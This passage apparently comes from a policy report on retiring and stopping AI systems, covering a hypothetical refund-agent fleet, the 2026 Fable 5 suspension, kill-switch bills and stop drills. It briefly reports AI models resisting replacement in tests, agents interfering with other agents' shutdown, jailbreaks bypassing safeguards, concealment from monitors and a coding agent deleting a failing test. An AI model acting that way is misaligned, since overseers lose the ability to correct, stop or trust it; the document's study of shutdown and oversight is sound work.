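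In retiring Power Peg, Knight also missed three chances to prevent the accident. If it had deleted the code in 2003, the flag would have had nothing to start. If it had used a new flag in 2012, the old code on the eighth server would not have responded to it. A second technician might have noticed that one server still had the old program.

Even a careful technician needs that second check. A technician with a 1 per cent chance of missing any one server has a 7.7 per cent chance of missing at least one of eight (1 − 0.99⁸). If a colleague catches nine out of ten such mistakes, the chance falls to 0.8 per cent. Software that compares the program on every server would probably do better than either of them, if the inventory lists all eight.

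### Retiring the refund fleet

The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (2023) contains a provision on decommissioning, GOVERN 1.7. It asks organisations to have procedures for phasing out AI systems safely and without increasing risks. The provision is a single sentence, so each organisation has to work out the steps. Suppose the retailer is replacing its refund fleet with a new system. It could proceed as follows:

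1. **Notify dependants.** The service manager tells the owner of every service on the dependency list when the fleet will stop and what will replace it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, which would be a reasonable minimum here too.
2. **Stop new work.** The fleet changes to draining, new requests go to the replacement, and staff disable the jobs and triggers that start refunds.
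3. **Finish or cancel old work.** Staff look up every refund with an unknown outcome at the payments service. If one in 10,000 has an unknown outcome, the fleet's last week leaves about 30 to check. The fleet is then suspended.
4. **Revoke access.** Staff revoke the payments key, the email and voucher accounts, the model provider's key and any access to customer records.
5. **Delete the identity.** The fleet's account disappears from the company's identity system and from every service that holds a copy of it.
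6. **Settle the data and logs.** The risk officer decides what to keep, for how long and who may read it.
7. **Verify.** Someone outside the team tries the old credentials, looks for running copies and searches the servers for the old code.
8. **Close the record.** The service manager and the risk officer sign the change to "retired", and the entry names the person who will handle later complaints.

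In an emergency, the retailer blocks refunds before telling anyone. A planned retirement can begin with the notice because the fleet is working properly and another two months of refunds do no harm. If the retailer is retiring the fleet because of fraud, it should suspend the fleet before starting step 1.

The dependency list will probably be incomplete. The retailer can find some of the missing services by leaving the fleet suspended before deleting anything, since a service that still relies on the fleet will fail and its owner will complain. The suspension should last longer than the longest interval between runs of any job. A one-week suspension would catch a monthly accounting job less than a quarter of the time, while five weeks would always catch it. Until step 5, the retailer can restore the fleet by issuing new credentials.

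Deciding which data to keep takes more judgement than the other steps. The retailer needs payment records, approvals and the status history to answer a dispute several years later. It should also keep the fleet's instructions, settings and model version for each period, because the payment log alone won't show why an agent refused someone. Customers' conversations contain personal information, and privacy law may require the retailer to delete them once it no longer needs them. The retailer should not leave the old agents' saved notes where the new fleet can read them.

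For step 7, the verifier should also search backups and server templates. If an engineer restores a six-month-old backup after a crash, the old programs and account could return with it. The credentials should no longer work, but leftover code is a risk in itself, as Power Peg shows. The gateway should refuse the fleet's old identifier indefinitely and raise an alarm if anyone uses it, because a refund request from a retired fleet means an earlier step failed.

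When a team closes a system's record, it should write down why the system was retired. Biometric Update describes a suicide-prevention tool that the US Department of Veterans Affairs retired in January 2023, which GAO used as an example of what agencies lose when they don't record lessons. At the retailer, the team choosing the next refund system should be able to read that the last one approved forged damage photographs, or it may buy another system with the same weakness.

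### Why revoking access is not the same as deleting an identity

An identity is an account, and a credential is a key to it. The account also has an owner, group memberships and permissions, all of which remain when staff revoke the fleet's payments key. If an administrator issues a new key to the account a year later, that key will have the old permissions, including permission to pay refunds.

South therefore argues that revoking an agent's current credentials is not enough when an organisation decommissions the agent or suspects that someone has compromised its identity. The organisation should send a formal signal that permanently removes the identity and all its entitlements. SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) is a protocol that already does this for people. When an employee leaves, the human resources system can trigger a message that updates or removes the person's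 accounts in other services.

For the refund fleet, one SCIM "delete" operation in the company's identity system would have to reach the payments service, the email system, the order database and the voucher company. If the voucher company ignores the message, its copy of the account survives. If the fleet has accounts with ten services, and each independently has a 98 per cent chance of processing the deletion, the chance that all ten do so is only 82 per cent. Sending a deletion, like sending a revocation, therefore doesn't prove that it worked, so the verifier should ask each service whether the account still exists.

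SCIM's extension for agents was still an experimental draft when South described it in October 2025. It would give agents their own type of entry, with owners and group memberships, so that companies could manage them much as they manage employees. Someone may have to delete an agent's account by hand on services that don't support the extension, and the inventory should list those services.

Staff should delete the account only after revocation and after the old work has ended, because they may need it to find its unfinished tasks. Deleting the account doesn't prove that delegated authority has ended elsewhere, so staff need to check each carrier of that authority separately.

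The retailer should still keep the fleet's inventory entry, which is only a description and, unlike the account, cannot log in to anything.

### What a retired system leaves behind

The fleet's decisions may continue to affect customers after all its programs and accounts are gone. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) defines AI debris as the institutional, social and technical remnants of an AI system that continue to influence an organisation after the system ends. The paper distinguishes six kinds and gives a question for identifying each.

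| Kind of debris | Question for an auditor | Possible example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Do current records still contain the system's classifications? | Customers' files still say "suspected fraud" |
| Procedural | Does the workflow still assume that the system's outputs exist? | A form still asks staff for the fleet's risk score |
| Capability | Could staff do the task competently without the system? | Nobody has assessed a damage claim by hand for two years |
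| Accountability | Can the organisation name the person responsible for putting things right? | Complaints go to a manager who has left |
| Equity | Are particular people still suffering from past decisions? | Customers wrongly denied refunds still haven't been paid |
| Legitimacy | Do outsiders distrust the organisation even if the system never affected them? | Shoppers who read about the errors buy elsewhere |

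Of what the old fleet leaves behind, data is the most likely to cause trouble for the new fleet. If the old fleet wrongly marked one request in a thousand as suspected fraud, it would leave about 15,800 false marks in a year. A new fleet that reads customers' files might refuse those people again, and its refusals would look like independent confirmation. Before the new fleet starts, staff should remove the old marks or at least label them with their source.

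Whether staff can do a system's work by hand matters when the system ends suddenly. The retailer's fleet handles 43,200 refunds a day. At three minutes each, processing them by hand would take 2,160 hours, or 270 eight-hour shifts, every day. The retailer can't keep that many people in reserve, but it can have a small team practise regularly and decide in advance which refunds are most urgent.

The paper is mainly conceptual and does not test its six categories or the decommissioning protocol it builds on them. It relies on two cases. In the first, Amazon developed a tool between 2014 and 2017 that scored job applicants and learned to penalise women. Amazon abandoned the project, but no independently verified account shows whether the tool changed how Amazon's recruiters worked afterwards. Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting effect at Amazon is an inference.

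From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit applications that might be fraudulent. The algorithm treated dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, more than a year after the authority stopped using the algorithm. According to government reports that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

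This clearly shows that harm can outlast a system, but not how much of the harm the algorithm caused. Officials decided to demand the repayments and kept demanding them, and the same rules would also have hurt people without a risk score. The case is also extreme. Most retired systems will leave much less harm behind, and nobody has measured the typical amount.

The protocol has 13 steps, several of which overlap with the retirement list above. It adds a review of whether staff still follow the old system's routines, a way for people to challenge its past decisions, and a named officer responsible for the remaining risk. Frimpong points out that an organisation that follows the protocol honestly produces a written account of its own failures, which others could use against it in court, while a competitor that skips the protocol avoids that risk. Frimpong therefore expects few organisations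 to adopt it voluntarily, and suggests that regulators or large customers should require it, with some legal protection for those who report mistakes in good faith, as in aviation.

### Keeping a retired model's weights

When the retailer retires its fleet, the model behind it usually continues to serve other customers. When the provider retires the model itself, it can delete or keep the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. Deleting every copy would make the retirement irreversible, short of training the model again.

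In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a small and inexpensive first step. Keeping models available to users costs more, and that cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models offered.

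The company gave four reasons for concern about retiring models. Some users value a particular model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Some Claude models have also misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 preferred to argue for its continued existence by ethical means, but took harmful actions when the scenario left no other option. Finally, models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, though the company considers this reason the most speculative.

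Anthropic believes that gentler retirement practices could reduce the risk of a model resisting replacement, but its announcement includes no test of this. The case for keeping weights is stronger when something has gone wrong. If the retailer discovers that its fleet refused thousands of valid claims last year, investigators may want to rerun the same model on those claims, changing one detail at a time, which they can't do if the provider has deleted the model.

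However, someone could steal a preserved model or restart it by mistake. This matters most if the provider withdrew the model because it was dangerous. The announcement contains no exception for such models. Stored weights cannot act without servers, software and credentials, so the provider can keep them offline, require two people to retrieve them and give each copy its own inventory entry.

As part of the same commitment, Anthropic interviews models before retiring them and stores the transcripts with the weights. It records their preferences but doesn't promise to act on them. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement and asked for a standard interview process, which the company then developed.

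*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service and, on request, to developers through the API. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter for its essays after the model expressed an interest in sharing its thoughts. The company has not promised to do the same for other models.

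Under Anthropic's general definition, requests to a retired model fail, but the exception means that a retired model may still be reachable. Retirement dates can also differ on the versions of Amazon's and Google's cloud services that those companies operate themselves. If the retailer has forgotten a copy of its fleet on one of these services, that copy may keep working after Anthropic's retirement date. The retailer should send a test request from each platform on its list after that date, and revoke its own keys whatever the result.

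## Who may order a stop, and what an order can reach

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic cut off all users of two of its models. The US government had ordered it to cut off only some of those users, but Anthropic couldn't tell which ones the order covered. Users had at most a few hours to find a replacement, compared with the weeks customers usually have when a provider retires a model on schedule.

The government could legally order a stop but had no technical means of carrying it out. Anthropic could carry it out, but only for all users at once. Legal power and technical ability often lie with different organisations. The retailer can block refunds at its gateway, while the model's provider can only cut the agents off from the model. A court or regulator may be able to order either company to act, but can't itself operate the gateway or the model.

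### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were one system with different safeguards. Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, describes their release in *The Law of Stop*. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

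Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received a letter from US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, the letter cited national security and demanded that Anthropic suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own employees, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic cut off all customers to make sure it complied. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had a 90-minute deadline.

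The law firm Greenberg Traurig says that, by Anthropic's account, the government was worried about a jailbreak that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. According to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026), the order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5, and the White House was concerned about China getting access. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Outsiders can't easily judge between the two sides because the government published neither the directive nor a specific security finding.

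The government first loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June. On 30 June, Anthropic announced in a notice that Willison (2026) reproduced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on both models. *Fable's Return and Fallout* dates the return of Fable 5 on Anthropic's own platforms to 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass. Customers had been without Fable 5 for about 19 days, more than six times as long as they had had access to it.

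The damage was limited because few businesses can have come to depend on a model within three days, and Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The users of Mythos 5 probably lost more, because they were defending computer systems with a model that had fewer restrictions than any Anthropic sold to the public, and an older model was a poorer substitute. If Anthropic was right that other public models had comparable abilities, attackers could switch to those in the meantime.

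The order may also have slowed the repair. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so some of the people who knew the model best may have been unable to work on the new filter. An order that stops a faulty system should let its engineers study it under supervision.

### Selective shutdown and tested fallbacks

Anthropic could have kept American users connected if it had been able to separate them from everyone else, but a provider can sort its users only by what it has already recorded. If the retailer had been a customer, Anthropic would probably have known the company's name and billing address but not the nationality of each employee and shopper who messaged an agent, and it could hardly have found that out in 90 minutes.

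Collecting everyone's nationality in case of a future order would be intrusive. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of ways to govern running AI models, notes that identity checks are harder at this stage than for training. A training run involves a large, identifiable customer and a long computing job, whereas a running model receives huge numbers of small requests, many from other software. Monitoring each request also intrudes more on users' privacy.

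Preparing to cut off access by account, region or type of task would be more practical, because providers need those divisions anyway. But a narrower stop may not satisfy whoever orders it. The Fable order concerned cybersecurity tasks, which Fable 5 already blocked, and the jailbreak was a way round that block. The government had little reason to trust another partial block until Anthropic had shown that it worked.

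A selective shutdown still cuts off the customers the order covers. The retailer is a European company, so an order against foreign nationals would have cut it off even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans. The letter arrived at 23:21 on a Friday in central Europe. If the refund fleet had depended on Fable 5, about 820,000 refunds worth €33 million would have come due before the model was available again.

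The retailer therefore needs a fallback. An older model from the same provider is the easiest to switch to, and would have worked in June, but it fails if the next order covers the whole provider. A model from another provider avoids that problem. For simple cases, the retailer could replace the model with ordinary software that pays any refund under €50 once the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel. If that left a tenth of refunds for staff, the retailer would need 27 eight-hour shifts a day instead of 270.

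Approving a new model takes time, so the retailer should give the backup its own record, refund limits and approval months in advance, and test it on real requests. Otherwise it may discover during the emergency that the backup misreads the payments service's replies.

An automatic switch to a backup model can also defeat a stop, and the error message may not explain why the first model is unavailable. The retailer could let the backup answer customers' questions immediately but hold refunds until a manager has read the provider's notice. If the notice concerns a dispute between the provider and a government, the manager can let the backup handle refunds too. If it concerns the fleet's own behaviour, the retailer should suspend the whole fleet, including the backup.

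### Stopping duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for stopping an AI system among the provider, the operator and the authorities. It treats systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, as high-risk. The July 2026 amendments, known as the Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems but not the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

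| Article | Who acts | What the Act requires or allows | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider of a high-risk system | Must design it so that the operator's staff can interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
| 20 | Provider of a high-risk system | Must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act's rules, as appropriate, and inform its distributors and operators | The same dates |
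| 26 | Operator of a high-risk system | Must suspend use if following the provider's instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and inform the provider and the authorities | The same dates |
| 93 | European Commission | May request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it | 2 August 2026 |

The retailer's refund agents would probably fall outside the high-risk list, so the first three articles wouldn't apply to them. A company that used agents to reject job applicants would have to comply with those articles.

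Article 14 requires the provider to make it possible to stop the system, but sets no maximum stop time. It also doesn't define a safe state, which is hard to do for a fleet with half-finished refunds. Perez finds that other laws that mention interruption are similarly vague and seldom specify who may stop a system, when they may do so, or who is responsible if nobody acts in time.

Under Article 26, an operator who can suspend a system must do so when they have good reason to think it is dangerous, even if the provider disagrees. The operator's judgement therefore matters more than the stop control, and the article also requires operators to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

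Article 93 comes closest to the US order of June. It lets the Commission ask a provider to withdraw a model from the whole EU market. The Act calls this a request, but a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. The power suits a model that is unsafe to sell, but would be too slow for a fleet that is losing money every second.

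In the United States, the main guidance is voluntary. MANAGE 2.4 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations have ways to supersede, disengage or deactivate systems whose performance or results don't match their intended use, and make sure people understand who is responsible. Including "supersede" is useful because it covers replacing a system as well as stopping it.

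The US government also relies on requests. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but under protest. An executive order on advanced AI, signed a week before the Fable directive, had not given the government power to require approval of new models. Perez therefore concludes that neither stop was based on a law designed for the purpose.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

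The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the secretary of homeland security, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency, order a provider to slow or stop its AI system. The company would carry out the order on its own servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, and the government would have no switch of its own.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system and offers it to others through an API or hosted service, if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Revenue from the company's other products doesn't count. The secretary would update these definitions every year. The retailer is not covered, because it uses a model without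 selling access to it.

Within 90 days of enactment, the secretary would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to keep four technical abilities. The secretary would also have to consider requiring a set of milder measures. Anadolu Agency and *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) both describe throttling as a required ability, but the bill's text leaves that decision to the secretary.

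| Measure at the provider | In the bill | Effect on the retailer's refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use | Required | The fleet loses the model; other customers keep it |
| Stop the model from producing output | Required | Agents can't plan new refunds with it, but those already requested may go out |
| End users' access | Required | The same, for every customer |
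| Shut down the system | Required | The same, for every customer |
| Throttle the model, users' access or computing power | For the secretary to consider | At half speed, the fleet still pays out €36,000 an hour |
| Disable or restrict a capability | For the secretary to consider | If the model can't call tools, agents can answer questions but not request refunds |
| Move dependent work to a backup or an earlier version | For the secretary to consider | Refunds continue, with or without the fault |

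A provider can base suspensions on patterns of use better than any of its customers can. If fraudsters used the same trick on 50 retailers, each retailer might see a handful of odd refunds, while the provider could see the same wording arriving through 50 accounts. However, the provider can't see which refunds were deserved, so it would also risk cutting off honest customers.

The secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident had occurred. The bill defines four kinds, all of which must happen outside structured testing:

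- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it.
- Unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The damage threshold is so high that even if every refund were fraudulent, the retailer's fleet would need nearly two months to lose $100 million. The loss-of-control trigger requires no minimum harm. The bill gives serious examples, such as a system that gains unauthorised access to its own weights, but a coding agent that deleted a failing test to finish its task could also be pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The main protection against a disproportionate response is a requirement that the order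 match the nature and immediacy of the incident.

A company that receives an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating data, tell affected operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the government would then have to verify. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary gave no answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

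The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for a restart. After Fable 5, this is a serious gap, since customers need to know whether to wait for a model or replace it. Perez points out that Anthropic restored service in stages, depending on evidence, and that existing stop laws barely address how service should resume.

Penalties would reach $2 million for each day of an ordinary violation and $20 million for each day of disobeying an emergency order. A company that earned $500 million a year from its system would take in about $1.4 million a day, so either penalty would exceed its daily revenue from the system. A company that earned a hundred times as much could pay $20 million a day and still keep most of that revenue. The government could also ask a court to intervene.

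One exception in the bill could weaken the duty to keep a working switch. If a technical defect causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery, the violation no longer counts. A company whose switch failed in an emergency because of a software bug might avoid a penalty by fixing the bug afterwards. The exception makes sense for small faults found in routine checks, and Congress could limit it to those.

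### The arguments for and against the bill

The sponsors, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, argue that no rule currently requires developers to be able to intervene when their systems behave dangerously. Lieu also wants the government to have clear authority and a clear process. His office describes the use of an export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as awkward, and the facts support this, because a rule about foreigners' access also stopped American users, with no published reasoning.

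Supporters also make a commercial case. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares control systems to the brakes that let cars go fast, and expects developers with reliable controls to win customers in riskier markets. The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut powerful systems down. The poll is evidence of public support, but not that such a guarantee is technically possible.

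Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security called a universal kill switch nearly impossible to build, but he was thinking of something much broader than this bill, which covers only large providers' own systems. Perez objects to the term "kill switch" because it suggests an engineering task, when the harder work is deciding who may stop a system, on what evidence, with what right of appeal, and who is responsible for a stop that fails or was unnecessary.

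The bill names the decision-maker, lists the triggers, provides for an appeal and would require the secretary to report each order to Congress. It would also meet part of Anthropic's demand, made during the June dispute, for a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. But it doesn't require the secretary to show the company the evidence, and an official who misused the power could keep a lawful service offline during the appeal.

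The bill also fits poorly with the two events its sponsors say it addresses. In the Fable 5 case, the government acted on a demonstrated bypass, and it is doubtful whether that would count as a covered incident. The secretary can't issue an emergency order merely because an incident seems likely. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a structured test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The government could reply that the agents had left the controlled environment by the time they attacked another company, but an emergency law shouldn't depend on winning that argument.

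Timing may explain the mismatch. The draft is dated 13 July 2026, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the breach. The sponsors introduced it on 23 July and could still amend it to cover tests that escape.

The bill, H.R. 9917, was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to a leadership post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If it doesn't pass by then, its supporters must introduce it again.

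### California's study of a kill switch

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 to explore a mandatory kill switch for the most advanced models. The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that the order doesn't impose one. Two state agencies had until 16 November to recommend whether California should change its law. On 23 September, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) presented the experts who would advise on the order.

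The order goes further than the federal bill in one respect, by requiring the agencies to consider whether a kill switch is technically feasible and effective, and whether independent experts could continually verify its effectiveness. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the agencies must also consider placing independent auditors in AI laboratories and broadening the loss-of-control incidents that companies have to report.

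CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that Newsom vetoed a similar requirement in 2024. The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly. In explaining his new order, Newsom blamed the federal government for failing to create meaningful oversight.

Congress could still restrict what California does. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a separate federal bill, would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to a summary that one of its sponsors published on 19 November, the bill would instead keep state laws that protect people better than the federal rules. Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu opposes federal rules that cap state protections.

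### Downloaded weights and software that switches models

An order to a provider works because the model runs on the provider's servers, or on servers it can control. Some developers instead publish their models' weights, so that anyone can download a model and run it on their own machines. If the retailer ran its refund agents this way, they would keep working even if the developer went out of business. This is an attractive fallback for the retailer because no provider or foreign government can switch the model off remotely, but it also means that an order to the developer would not stop the model.

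A developer that has released a model's weights for download could stop offering them, but couldn't recall the existing copies. If 10,000 organisations had the weights and 99 per cent obeyed a request to delete them, 100 organisations would still have copies and could make more.

Regulators have already faced a simpler version of this problem. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, which had collected users' photographs without proper consent, to delete the face-recognition models it had trained on them. In 2024, the commission ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models built from images of people and barred it from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. *The Law of Stop* points out that the government relied in both cases on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted the models, because an outsider can't easily confirm that no copy remains.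 The regulator knew which company held the models in these cases, but it may not know who holds a model whose weights have been published.

An order can still reach organisations that many users depend on. In the 2014 *Google Spain* case, the EU's highest court required Google to remove links to a newspaper page from searches for a person's name, even though the page stayed online. This made the page much harder to find, and the court did not have to pursue each publisher. A government could similarly order websites to stop distributing a dangerous model, or cloud companies to stop renting servers to people who run it.

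Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, checking or restricting AI models in use and found that major commercial providers already have the underlying technology for 15 of them in production. This finding depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the model. Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that runs a model itself. Fine-tuning (training a model further) can remove safeguards built into the model, but not controls on the surrounding platform.

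These ratings rest mainly on Ansari's judgement of evidence from four companies. A second person rated seven of the 20 methods and agreed exactly on five. The broad limitation is better supported than the individual ratings, because a provider can't refuse a request that never reaches its servers.

Agent software that switches between models creates a similar gap, even when no one has downloaded model weights. Suppose the homeland security secretary orders provider A to suspend the retailer's account because the agents are attacking another company's systems. When provider A's model becomes unavailable, the agents' software sends the next request to provider B. The new model receives the same instructions, tools and credentials, and the attack continues. The retailer could suspend the whole fleet, but under the US bill the secretary could order only "the covered entity at issue", and the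 retailer is not a covered entity.

Perez proposes a duty to keep a working stop control at each point where someone can halt an agentic system, along with an emergency power over infrastructure such as cloud services. For the refund fleet, this would extend the duty from the model's provider to the retailer and the payments service. Many more companies would need switches and trained staff, which is hard to justify for an office assistant that drafts text. A law of this kind would therefore need a threshold based on what an agent can do as well as on the cost of training its model.

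### How often people stopped harmful systems

*The Law of Stop* also estimates how often AI incidents involve a stop. Perez took 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm or near harm involving AI, and excluded 187 in which the AI was incidental. Of the remaining 1,213 incidents, 972 (80 per cent) involved no stop.

In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, the legal authority or the technology to stop it was missing. Perez classified no incident as impossible to stop in principle. Most of the 241 stops came from a company's decision, a regulator, a court or an infrastructure provider, and only 32 were automatic technical cutoffs.

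Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified every incident separately. Perez resolved their disagreements by applying rules fixed in advance and by reviewing difficult cases himself. The models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of cases (Cohen's kappa 0.46) and on whether a stop had been feasible in 60 per cent (kappa 0.32). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but these scores are still modest. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and reclassified five.

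The definition of a stop also affects the result. Perez did not count a withdrawal after a completed harm, so the case of a security robot that hit a child in a shopping mall was recorded as "no stop", although the mall docked its robots within days. Yet Perez counted Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests as a stop, although it also came after the harm, when a car had killed a pedestrian. Perez also counted an Australian court's decision on a debt raised by an automated system, although the government had already abandoned the method. Counting the disputed stops as "no stop" would raise the no-stop share to about 86 per cent, but counting every later withdrawal as a stop would lower it.

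More importantly, the database collects things that went wrong, so it is unlikely to include cases where a kill switch prevented harm. Most entries involve deepfakes, misinformation and similar harms, which have little to do with a refund agent. The 80 per cent figure describes reported incidents, not how often kill switches fail.

Perez reports that legal authority was missing in 506 of the 632 cases and technology in 126. That result is partly due to a coding rule that counted harm from AI-generated content spread through online platforms as a legal gap. The pattern is very different when the incidents are grouped by how independently the system acted. The following counts come from Perez's published totals and percentages, and the stopped and unused columns are calculated from them.

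| System | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that only return an output or react to a momentary condition | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a person's decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agents that act over several steps with little supervision | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

For agents, the most common outcome was that someone could have stopped the system and didn't. The next most common failure was missing technology, and missing authority was rare. This suggests that a law granting the power to order a stop would have helped in few of the recorded agent cases. The evidence is thin, though. Perez warns that the classification by independence is among the least reliable. Of the 30 agent cases with missing technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots and only six software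 agents. The database snapshot dates from May 2026, before the summer's incidents with autonomous hacking agents.

A stop control can go unused even when using it requires no special authority or technical knowledge. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. The stop button was marked, and anyone could press it. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later.

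## Testing whether the switch works

An auditor learns very little from the statement "We have a kill switch," because almost no test result could prove it wrong. The retailer can make a testable claim by stating what stops, how soon, under what conditions and on what evidence.

| Part of the claim | At the retailer | A result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every refund issued on the fleet's authority, including those from helpers and scheduled jobs | The nightly retry pays one refund |
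| Time | No refund more than 70 seconds after an employee presses the switch | A refund after 71 seconds |
| Conditions | Up to 60 refunds a minute, with or without the status service, and after any restart | Refunds resume when a server restarts |
| Evidence | The payments service's own records for the next 24 hours | A gap in the records, which leaves the claim unproven |

The stop-time formula gives 70 seconds by adding 60 for the longest lease to 10 for writing the status and finishing refunds that have already passed the gateway. At the usual rate, a system that meets this claim could still issue up to 35 refunds, worth €1,400 in total, after someone presses the switch.

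### A drill for the refund fleet

In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill for telecoms operators. An employee gives a test agent several harmless tasks, including a queued account update, and withdraws its permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions and delegated tasks have stopped and the credentials no longer work. The retailer could do the same with €1 refunds to its own accounts, so a failed drill would cost almost nothing.

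Just before the stop, the drill team starts six kinds of work:

| Work | How the team starts it | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | One reply requests two refunds, and one of them waits for approval | A supervisor approves it after the stop and the money goes out |
| In progress | The payments service takes several seconds over a refund | The refund goes through after the 70 seconds |
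| Retried | A request times out just before the stop | The second attempt succeeds after the 70 seconds |
| Delegated | The courier's test agent checks a return, and its answer triggers a refund | The refund follows when the answer arrives |
| Queued | Ten refunds wait in the payout queue | Any of them goes out after the 70 seconds |
| Scheduled | A retry job is due 15 minutes after the stop | The job pays a refund |

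A real model might not request two refunds at once on the day of the test, so a stand-in program can supply fixed replies instead. The team should also run some "stand-down drills", as Homeland Security News Wire calls them, with the real model and several agents working together. In a study described in Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, Amelie Knecht and colleagues tested 17 models and found that one agent interfered with another's shutdown in 38.3 per cent of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4 per cent of control runs. These controlled experiments don't show how often deployed agents would do this, but a drill with a single agent could not reveal such interference.

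The team should write down what counts as a failure before testing starts, or someone may explain away a late refund afterwards. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) set the rule for each test in advance and recorded each effect at the point when the tool could no longer undo it. For a refund, that is when the payments service accepts it.

### Timing the last refund

Suppose an employee presses the switch at 10:00:00. The dashboard shows "suspended" at 10:00:02, the last gateway confirms at 10:00:05, and the payments service accepts its last refund at 10:00:41. The stop time is 41 seconds, although the dashboard shows "suspended" after two.

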